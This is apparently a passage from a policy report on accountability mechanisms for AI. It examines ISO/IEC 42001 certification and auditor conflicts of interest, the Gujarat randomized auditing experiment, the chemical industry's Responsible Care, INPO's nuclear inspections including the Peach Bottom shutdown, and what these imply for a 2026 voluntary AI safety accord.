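Most companies that build or sell AI software have no accreditor like those that inspect hospitals and colleges, but they can earn a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The company chooses and pays its auditor and decides which of its activities the audit covers. The certificate is voluntary, but corporate customers have begun to ask vendors for it, which may give it a wider reach than the health care programs. An auditor may be lenient with a client who can hire someone else, and a randomized experiment on factories in India tested this concern.

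### Three levels of checking

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, but they don't inspect anyone. A company sets up an AI management system, which consists of policies, assigned roles and regular checks for the AI it builds, sells or uses. A certification firm audits that system against the standard. As elsewhere in the ISO system, a national accreditation body checks the certification firm, here against a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006.

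This last level is still new for AI. ANAB, the US accreditation body, adds its own rule to ISO/IEC 42006. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reviews certifiers' documents against ISO/IEC 42006 clause by clause, using its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). By September 2026, the joint body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers for AI (Lagonsin, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, 2026). BSI, the British standards company, holds accreditations from the American, British and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026).

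Canada's accreditation body started with a pilot, which Sartoretto describes in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*. The pilot included audits of organizations against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and, in a separate track, reviews of particular AI products. Its main lesson was that the standard is "intentionally general". The Canadians concluded that, for riskier uses, the standard needs a companion scheme for the industry concerned, with criteria that an auditor can test and rules for choosing samples, as food safety programs already have.

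A certifier can also sell certificates without accreditation, in which case no accreditation body checks its work. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, the first certifier that Canada accredited for AI, warns buyers about cheap unaccredited certificates. Costa's firm competes with those sellers, but the warning is sound. Accreditation doesn't remove the financial conflict of interest, though, because the company pays the certifier and the certifier pays the accreditation body.

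iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) forbids certifiers from ever advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carrying out their internal audits, even under another name. Certifiers may teach public courses, and they may assess a client before an audit, but only to decide what the audit will cover and whether the client is ready. These conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the ones Medicare will apply to hospital accreditors from 2027, which still let accreditors sell advice to a hospital early in its three-year cycle.

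That last exception leaves room for services that resemble advice. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a brochure from the accounting firm KPMG's Swiss branch, advertises a "pre-audit" that identifies gaps before the audit, along with certification and help building a management system. KPMG notes that it may not be able to sell all of these services to companies it audits. A list of gaps is not formally advice, but a client can use it in much the same way.

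The qualifications for auditors are modest. An auditor needs four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI, plus at least 24 hours of training and some supervised experience. The team leader would normally have taken part in at least three AI management audits. For up to two years after publication in 2025, three information security audits count instead, because few people had done AI management audits. The team as a whole must also understand the client's technology and industry. A team could meet these requirements without including anyone who has validated a medical prediction model.

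### A small company seeks a certificate

Suppose the sepsis software at the 90-bed hospital comes from a company with 40 employees. Several hospitals have asked the company for proof that it manages AI responsibly, so it decides to seek a certificate. KPMG's account of the process and ISO/IEC 42006 show roughly what would happen.

The company first chooses the scope, meaning the products, processes and sites that its management system covers. It could choose "development and support of the sepsis alarm", or only the chatbot that answers customers' billing questions, which would be quicker and cheaper. Either way, it could truthfully tell a hospital that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

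It then assesses the risks within that scope, including the effects on people outside the company. For the alarm, these risks might include missed cases among dialysis patients, so many false alarms that nurses start ignoring them, and an update that changes the results at only some hospitals.

Next the company chooses controls, which are measures to deal with those risks. An annex to the standard lists reference controls, with guidance on putting each into practice. The company records its choices in a "statement of applicability", which also explains any omissions from the list. If it commits to testing every update on 2,000 old patient records before release and reviewing hospitals' complaints every month, an auditor can check whether it does so. The company also has to audit itself and have its managers review the results.

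Before the outside audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If so, the certifier must decide whether a proper audit is still possible, and refuse to go ahead if it isn't. This judgment is difficult, and the certifier has a financial incentive to proceed because it earns nothing from an audit it refuses.

In the first stage of the audit, the auditors read the company's documents and look for gaps in the design of its AI management system. In the second, they check whether the company does what it wrote down. They interview the people responsible for the software, inspect the controls in the company's systems, and examine records of monitoring and internal audits. If the company promised to test every update, they might pick the March release and ask for the results, much as a hospital surveyor running a tracer would.

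Auditors record any failure to meet a requirement in their report as a non-conformity. The company must correct it and show evidence before the certifier decides on the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditors return every year for a smaller surveillance audit and carry out a full renewal audit in the third year. The company therefore sees its auditors more often than most hospitals see their accreditor, which is an advantage if attention fades between visits, as it seemed to in the studies of hospital surveys.

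KPMG gives no price but says the cost of certification depends on the company's size, its number of sites and AI uses, and how much groundwork it has already done. Many companies will also pay a consultant, since the certifier can't help them prepare.

### What the auditors test

The auditors test the company's procedures, not how its model behaves. Suppose the company sets a target for its alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, measures the rate every quarter, and records that it accepts the risk of missing the rest. If the alarm catches 62%, the auditors have no non-conformity to report. A competitor whose alarm catches 85% could fail the audit because its staff never wrote down who approves updates.

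KPMG lists "model validation", which tests whether a model is accurate, fair and hard to fool, as a separate service from certification. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to include a note that it does not authorize the company to label its products, processes or services as certified.

The audit still has some use for the hospital. If the company's records showed that the alarm's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% over a year and nobody had reacted, a competent auditor should notice. Such neglect is probably common in small companies, and a yearly visit from outsiders makes it less likely. But this type of audit catches a company that ignores its own standards much more easily than one whose standards are low.

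The scope limits the audit further. Announcements and certificates from real holders show how narrow it can be:

| Holder | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| AWS, Amazon's cloud business | Four named AI services |
| NTT DATA, a Japanese technology company | Developing and providing one generative AI product |
| Uniadex, also Japanese | One chat application for internal use |
| Auditdata, a Danish company | Its own use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work |

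These scopes come from AWS, two announcements by the certifier (TÜV Rheinland (2025) and TÜV Rheinland (2026)), and the certificate published by Auditdata (2026). It is not improper for a company to start with a narrow scope, and a narrow audit can be thorough. But it is misleading for a salesperson to shorten "certified for one internal chat application" to "certified".

A hospital can protect itself by reading the certificate. Auditdata's certificate gives the exact scope, the version and date of the statement of applicability, and the due date of the next yearly check. The hospital should also ask for the statement itself, because a company that left out a control on testing would say so there, not on the certificate.

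### Who holds certificates, and why

Nobody has published a reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for 2026. ISO's yearly survey first covered the standard in its 2025 edition, which counts accredited certificates valid at the end of that year. The announcement, Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, gives totals for the three most common standards but not for ISO/IEC 42001.

The best available estimates put the number of organizations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 between 350 and 400. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) gives about 350 by the middle of 2026, citing industry estimates. *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release on LiveNews.co.nz, gives fewer than 400 in October. NovelVista sells courses on the standard and benefits if it seems popular, while the release comes from Aventra Group, a newly certified Malaysian company that benefits if its certificate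 seems rare. Because their incentives differ, the similar figures are somewhat reassuring, although both may come from the same original guess. The AI standard is still tiny compared with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, for which Global ACI counted 1,611,729 certificates.

Buyers can look up a supplier in IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates, but it is incomplete. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use it and warns in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that publishing data there may be unlawful.

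Known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include large technology companies, advisers and small vendors. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Two advisory firms, KPMG Canada (2026) and the Australian risk consultancy Revio, say that going through certification helps them advise clients who face the same questions. *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (iomtoday.co.im, 2026) reports that auditors raised no non-conformities at one small vendor, a technology group on the island.

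Organizations that mainly use AI are rarer among certificate holders, though Atalayar's *Iberdrola España, a pioneer in certifying its Artificial Intelligence Management System* reports that two energy companies in the Iberdrola group are certified. This rarity makes commercial sense because the certificate is most valuable to a company that has to persuade other companies to trust it, and a hospital, for example, has no customer who would ask for one.

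Purchasing departments make the standard spread. A large company may spend months checking a new software vendor, and a certificate is supposed to shorten that. Aventra claims that its clients can "entirely bypass" such reviews. The IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, began offering a connection that feeds certificate data into companies' purchasing software (IAF 2025). Once a buyer adds a box for ISO/IEC 42001 to its supplier form, every vendor without a certificate has to explain why, and may in turn ask its own suppliers for one.

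The certificate could also do harm, because a 90-bed hospital that would have asked the sepsis company for test results on similar patients might accept the certificate instead. The hospital would then have replaced a rough check of the product with a careful check of the paperwork. The certificate is most useful when it saves the hospital time on questions about policies and responsibilities, leaving more time to ask how well the alarm works.

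The standard also has gaps as a route to legal compliance. KPMG presents the certificate as a practical way to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act. CEPA explains that European standards bodies published a different standard for providers of high-risk AI in July 2026, and that companies following it will be presumed to comply with the Act's matching requirements once the European Commission recognizes it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption, and it does not replace assessment by notified bodies, the Act's own outside assessors, discussed below.

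CEPA expects many companies to want both standards, and small vendors to struggle with the cost. A company of 40 people may need much of one person's year to prepare, while a cloud provider can hand the job to an existing compliance department. Some smaller companies will therefore say that they "align" with the standard, which costs nothing, instead of getting certified. In a survey that BSI published, 26% of organizations reported taking steps to align.

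### What ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. It has the same basic structure as the older standards ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for environmental management, under which a company writes its own objectives and procedures and pays a certifier to check that it follows them. Decades of research on these older standards have found more favorable results than a skeptic would expect.

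*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterward. Those that survived also had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

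Better management may not have caused the growth. In *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006), Terlaak and King followed US manufacturing facilities over 11 years and also found that certified ones grew faster. Improvements in their operations did not explain the growth, and the effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate worked partly as a signal, which won customers whether or not the factory had changed. AI vendors are especially hard for buyers to judge, so a certificate would probably help their sales a good deal.

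The results for ISO 14001 are better evidence of a change in behavior, because they concern pollution rather than sales. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities that joined ISO 14001 complied better with the government's rules than those that didn't. Since cleaner facilities might be more likely to join, the researchers modeled the decision to join and adjusted for it. The adjustment depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check, but it makes the study considerably stronger than a plain comparison.

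Researchers who studied certified organizations from the inside reported less favorable findings. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, conducted case studies of nine and found that daily practice often had little to do with the documented system. Staff treated much of the paperwork as a ceremony to perform for the auditors. Nine organizations are too few to show how common this is, but interviews can reveal box-ticking that a statistical study of 3,700 facilities would miss.

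These findings can be reconciled because certified companies differ. An average improvement can come from half of them taking the standard seriously while the other half do the minimum. Outside scrutiny seems to matter. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006), a survey of certified firms in China, found that firms put the standard into practice more thoroughly when customers cared about it, monitored them and were likely to punish failures. If that holds for AI, a hospital that reads the certificate's scope and asks about last year's non-conformities gets a better vendor than one that only checks whether a certificate exists.

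A factory that does a bad job of following ISO 14001, an older management standard, still has a government limit on its chimney emissions and an inspector who can measure them. Most uses of AI have no such limit or measurement, so more depends on ISO/IEC 42001 itself.

### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike the studies above, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) isolates the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor. It reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

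Gujarat already required many plants to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution and report the readings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The system's design resembled ISO certification, except that the regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limits, in serious cases by closing it.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform changed four things:

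- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The program assigned one at random.
- The plant no longer paid the auditor. The money came from a central pool, at a fixed rate.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and took the same measurements again. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

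In the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit. Carelessness alone would not explain this, because careless readings would have scattered on both sides of the true values.

Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't. Some auditors worked in both groups during the same period, using the same instruments, and they too reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system, which had no say over the fee. The old results are therefore hard to blame on incompetent or unusually dishonest auditors.

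An independent survey at the end of the experiment also found that emissions from plants in the reformed system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than from the others, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator once it could see their true readings. The result is rare because it links a change in auditors' incentives to a reduction in pollution that people nearby would breathe.

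The experiment has two main limits as a guide to AI. First, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the results don't separate their effects. Second, the plants cut their emissions because a regulator could act on the auditors' reports. Honest reports to a regulator that did nothing would probably have had much less effect on emissions.

The corruption found among auditors in Gujarat may be less likely at BSI or KPMG, which have global reputations to protect. But a large study of private auditors working for multinational brands also found a link between who pays for an audit and what auditors report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers around the world. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit and when the same individuals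 had audited the factory before. They reported more when the team had better training. The study wasn't randomized, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest.

### What an AI scheme could copy

Central payment would be the easiest feature to copy. A national accreditation body could collect a fee from each company that wants a certificate and pay the certifier from the pooled fees. The fee would not be hard to set, because ISO/IEC 42006 already has a mandatory annex on how long an audit should take. Each company would still pay for its own audit but could no longer threaten to take its business to another certifier.

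Random assignment fits well with indirect payment, since a client who doesn't pay the auditor directly has less claim to choose one. Companies will object that an unfamiliar auditor might not understand their technology, or might also work for a competitor. The first objection is reasonable, and the accreditation body could address it by drawing only from certifiers qualified in the relevant field. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses the second, because it already requires the certifier and client to agree on safeguards for trade secrets. Australia and New Zealand have only four accredited certifiers, so a draw there would offer little randomness.

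Backchecks, in which a second team repeats a random sample of audits, would probably matter most. If one audit in five were repeated, an auditor who went easy on three clients would have about a 49% chance of having at least one of those audits repeated. With fewer than 400 certificate holders worldwide, this would mean about 80 repeat audits a year, which is affordable. Accreditation bodies already watch certifiers at work, but auditors who know they are being watched will be on their best behavior. Medicare's new way of checking hospital accreditors has the same weakness.

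A backcheck needs something to measure. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney, but if two teams interview the same software company about its procedures and reach different conclusions, it's hard to tell which was wrong. A serious AI scheme would therefore need to test the model as well as audit the company, as the Canadian pilot suggested for riskier uses.

The company might report that its sepsis alarm catches 80% of cases, and the certifier might accept the figure. A laboratory could then run the alarm on 400 patient records the company had never seen, 100 of them from patients with sepsis. If the alarm caught only 61 of those 100, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and someone would have to find out whether the company's test or the auditor's check was at fault. Certifiers with many such gaps could earn less, as in the second year in Gujarat, or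 lose their accreditation.

The reform's consequences for the audited company are the hardest part to copy for software vendors. A plant in Gujarat could not escape the reform by hiring an auditor in another state, but a software company that dislikes random assignment in one country can buy its certificate in another, or buy an unaccredited one. Accreditation bodies are unlikely to act first, because the certifiers that pay them would lose business to certifiers under looser rules.

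Large buyers are in a better position. If several hundred hospitals that purchase together accepted only certificates that came from assigned auditors and covered the product being bought, a vendor of medical software would have little choice but to comply. The hospitals would also have to stop buying from vendors that failed. Otherwise, they would get more honest reports about their sepsis alarms, but the alarms themselves quite possibly wouldn't improve.

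## Industry-run programs in chemicals and nuclear power

Competitors can also push a company to manage its risks, particularly when one company's accident would hurt the whole industry. American nuclear utilities set up a program to hold its members to common standards after a disaster in 1979, and chemical companies did the same after one in 1984. The nuclear program sent inspectors to every plant and had the backing of a federal regulator. The chemical program at first had no inspectors or penalties, and the companies that joined cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't. Writers on AI policy often suggest the nuclear program as a model, so it matters which of the conditions it operated under also apply to AI companies.

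### The chemical industry's codes

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Americans held it against the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favorable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Nash, who compared industry-run programs, found that trade associations write environmental codes in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

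The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its Responsible Care program in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, had to follow ten general principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbors, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, and the safe use of products by customers, and together they listed more than 100 management practices.

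The codes described what companies should do without setting targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Much of the AI guidance for hospitals gives them the same freedom.

Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

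The association relied on embarrassment and shared advice instead, holding thousands of meetings a year where members discussed problems. This might have worked, because executives dislike looking bad in front of their peers, and a company with poor pollution controls could learn from a better one at little expense. But economists had reason to expect it to fail. If nobody checks, the most polluting companies gain most from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else and they can then do as little as they like. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified such collective action problems in the program.

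### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report the toxic chemicals they release each year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the program began. The program had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox compared them with the other companies in the industry.

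The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

The companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not. They also polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry. This fits the theory that polluters join to deflect criticism, but well-known companies with a lot to lose from a bad reputation joined too.

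From 1990 to 1996, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement. It was statistically significant in the main analysis but not when the researchers compared each company only with itself. The second test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way.

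King and Lenox also compared how fast companies cut their total emissions before and after 1990. The table gives the change in the yearly rate of reduction, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| Comparison | Non-members | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 faster | 1.7 faster |
| Companies, each compared with itself | 11.9 faster | 1.1 faster |
| Facilities | 13.1 faster | 5.7 faster |
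| Facilities, each compared with itself | 19.3 faster | 10.7 faster |

The paper concludes that members were improving no faster than before the program. This conclusion fits the company figures better than the facility figures, which show some acceleration. But non-members' improvement accelerated more than members' in every version of the analysis, and the difference was always statistically significant.

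The study can't show that joining made companies worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would make them look dirty in 1990 and leave them less room to improve later. The program may also have led neighbors and regulators to push companies outside it harder. The researchers' models explain only a small part of why some companies improved and others didn't. The results are still strong evidence against a large benefit, since a program that worked well should have put its members ahead on at least one of these measures.

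A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), had more data, following 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It also dealt better with the fact that companies chose whether to join, by using instrumental variables, which are factors that influence a company's decision to join but shouldn't otherwise affect its pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) class it, along with King and Lenox, among studies suggesting that such programs can be counterproductive, though they note that other researchers have found voluntary programs quite effective.

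Both studies measured pollution, which is an incomplete test of a program that began after an accident. King and Lenox left out accidents because they happen too rarely to reveal much about a single company, so members may have become safer in ways these results don't show.

### Adding outside checks

The association later made the program stricter. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and introduced a compulsory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, later described compulsory compliance and auditing as remarkable features of the program.

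The studies above can't show whether these changes reduced pollution, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and usually on impartial checks too. Citing a federal report, King also says that the research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise, but this is a researcher's view of their own research's influence, not a measurement of emissions. There is some evidence that checks help, since facilities certified under ISO 14001, the environmental standard with outside auditors, complied better with clean air rules.

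### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

The nuclear utilities' program began with inspections. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members are the companies that run US reactors.

INPO sends a team to each plant at intervals of a year or more, or sooner if it has concerns. The team includes peer evaluators, who are staff from other utilities. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with written performance objectives. At one plant, for example, the objective was for managers to monitor and improve daily work. The team found that managers weren't involved enough and recommended that they observe operators more often. It also checked which problems from earlier evaluations the plant had not fixed.

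The team then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in an "exit meeting", and INPO gives the plant a rating. In the 1980s the lowest rating was 5, or "marginal". INPO kept the ratings confidential but let the chief executives of its member utilities see how their plants compared. Confidentiality let utilities speak more openly than they would to a public inspector, but an executive with a poor rating still had to face peers who knew about it.

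Insurance added some financial pressure. As a condition of coverage, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, required the owner of at least one plant to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation. INPO also shared lessons from accidents and near misses at one plant with the others.

INPO could not close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant.

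### The Peach Bottom shutdown

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that INPO was good at spotting a badly run plant but could do little about one alone. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a confidential history of the case to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's team found clear signs of decline and told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest rating, and Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". The company's executives reacted defensively, so Pate sent a special letter and then met them privately in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the plant's control rods.

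The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also worried. In June 1986 it issued a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. INPO's rating improved slightly that autumn, from 5 to 4.

The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers saw serious misconduct and told the company's managers, who didn't fix it, so the engineers went to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

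Witnesses told the company's own investigators that nearly all the control room operators had been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months. They described video games, rubber band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO had to press the company hard before INPO staff could read the interviews in December 1987.

INPO became much tougher after the shutdown. It told a committee of the board that the company's approach hadn't really changed, and gave the plant the lowest rating again. In the January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but put most of the blame on senior managers, who had let the operators take the punishment. He also asked the company to pass the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin told the NRC that the letter contained no new substantive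 issues. Five days later, on February 3, 1988, Austin resigned, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety.

INPO therefore identified the right problem more than two years before the shutdown. None of the hospital or college accreditors' records described earlier shows such a clear early warning. But bad ratings, private meetings and letters did not make the executives act. The insurer was entitled to copies of the evaluations, yet Pate's history mentions no action by it. The shutdown resulted from a report by outside contractors to the NRC, which had the power to stop the plant running. INPO's criticism then had more influence, because the company couldn't restart the plant without the NRC's approval.

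INPO's secrecy also kept people living near Peach Bottom from knowing in January 1986 that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in the lowest category. Utilities might have told INPO less if it had published its ratings, but requiring it to report any plant with the lowest rating to the NRC would have preserved most of their candor.

### What the safety record can prove

In the two decades after INPO's founding, American reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often and ran for a much larger share of the year. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book is the main study of INPO, concluded that the organization had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, as King and Lenox report.

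That is plausible, but the figures can't prove it because every utility with a reactor joined, leaving no similar American plants outside INPO to compare with. Over the same period the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and some poorly performing plants closed, any of which would improve the averages. Utilities also earn more when their reactors keep running, so they had reason to prevent breakdowns even without INPO.

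The chemical industry's total toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is, fell by nearly half during the years that King and Lenox studied. Without the figures for non-members, most people would probably have mistakenly credited Responsible Care with the decline.

Several nuclear startups may stay outside INPO. Futurism, citing E&E News, reports that they are avoiding requests to join. They would hardly make a fair comparison group, since they are few and are building new kinds of reactor. But their reluctance shows that the industry's discipline depends partly on companies having existing plants to lose.

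### Why peers can be strict

The usual explanation for INPO's strictness is that every utility would suffer from an accident at any other. Another meltdown could have led to new rules, public opposition and perhaps closures across the country. Rees called the utilities "hostages of each other". A utility executive who learned that a competitor's operators were sleeping on duty had a selfish reason to want the problem fixed. Peer reviewers of colleges mostly lack this motive, because a failing college may even send a few more students to its neighbors.

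The strength of this motive depends on how many members there are and how much each would lose. Suppose a careless utility adds one chance in 1,000 each year of an accident that would cost each of 49 other utilities $500 million. The others each lose $500,000 a year on average, or $24.5 million together, so it is well worth paying inspectors to prevent this. Now suppose a careless hospital adds the same risk of an AI scandal that would cost each of 5,000 other hospitals $10,000 in extra paperwork. Each loses $10 a year on average, so hardly any would bother to act.

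Companies that are hurt by one another's accidents don't always regulate themselves strictly. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and Bhopal had shown them how much one company's accident could hurt the rest, yet Responsible Care was lenient for years. King and Lenox suggest this is partly because a trade association can protect a shared reputation by improving public perception instead of the industry's behavior. Advertising is cheaper than new pollution controls. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that failing to regulate hurts the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

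The nuclear industry also had the advantage of fewer members. Government regulation of electricity meant that utilities mostly didn't compete for customers, so they could let one another's staff into their control rooms. Its greatest advantage was what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Executives knew that if they ignored INPO, the NRC might step in.

### Whether AI developers resemble nuclear utilities

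Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from the nuclear and aviation industries and conclude that voluntary programs can help govern advanced AI. However, they chose two industries in which they believe industry bodies were key to improving safety. A study that included Responsible Care would probably be less encouraging.

The comparison has become more relevant since September 29, 2026, when six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The table compares the situations of these companies and of hospitals that use AI with the two older programs.

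| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI developers | Hospitals using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 | A few dozen | Six in the accord | Thousands |
| One member's accident hurts the rest | Somewhat | Severely | Probably, if it is large | Rarely |
| Inspection | None required | Teams that include peers | Outside auditors, not yet tested | Accreditors, with little on AI |
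| Penalties | None in practice | Poor ratings, seen by peers and an insurer | None under the accord | Loss of accreditation, but not over AI |
| Regulator in reserve | Yes, but it didn't enforce the codes | NRC, which can close a plant | No equivalent of the NRC | CMS, which controls Medicare payment |

AI developers are few enough for such a program, and they probably share some exposure to one another's accidents. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall the industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did to nuclear power. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, makes the same point and urges AI companies to copy the nuclear industry.

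But AI developers also compete fiercely, which weakens the motive. If one company's chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, many of its customers would switch to rivals, which might gain more than they lost. Only an accident big enough to bring regulation or public anger on all developers would have the effect that Three Mile Island had. Developers would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch how they train and test their models, so peer inspection would be harder. And the accord covers only American companies. Chernobyl damaged the reputation of American reactors even though INPO had no way to inspect the Soviet plant, and a disaster at a foreign AI developer might do the same to American developers.

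Inspection is the condition that developers could meet soonest. The accord calls for internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies are to hire the auditors by December 31, with dates in January for standards on their controls (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of these steps has one company inspect another. Each will hire its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed.

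The accord has no penalties either. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed, and the Peach Bottom case supports that view. A developer's executives could receive a damning audit, dispute it for two years and keep the model running, because no federal agency licenses AI developers as the NRC licenses reactors.

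The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, has the same weakness. It coordinates risk management among the leading developers, but an article in Lawfare says it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a new body modeled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Brokers can't simply leave that body, and a federal agency supervises it, so a close copy would add the missing conditions. A copy without federal supervision would be more like Responsible Care.

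### Whether hospitals and other deployers do

Organizations that use AI, known as deployers, are in almost the opposite position. There are thousands of hospitals, colleges and insurers, and a mistake by one of them rarely hurts the others. If one hospital's sepsis software misses a patient, other hospitals will probably never hear about it. One can't expect peers to be strict under these conditions, and the record of college accreditors suggests that they often aren't.

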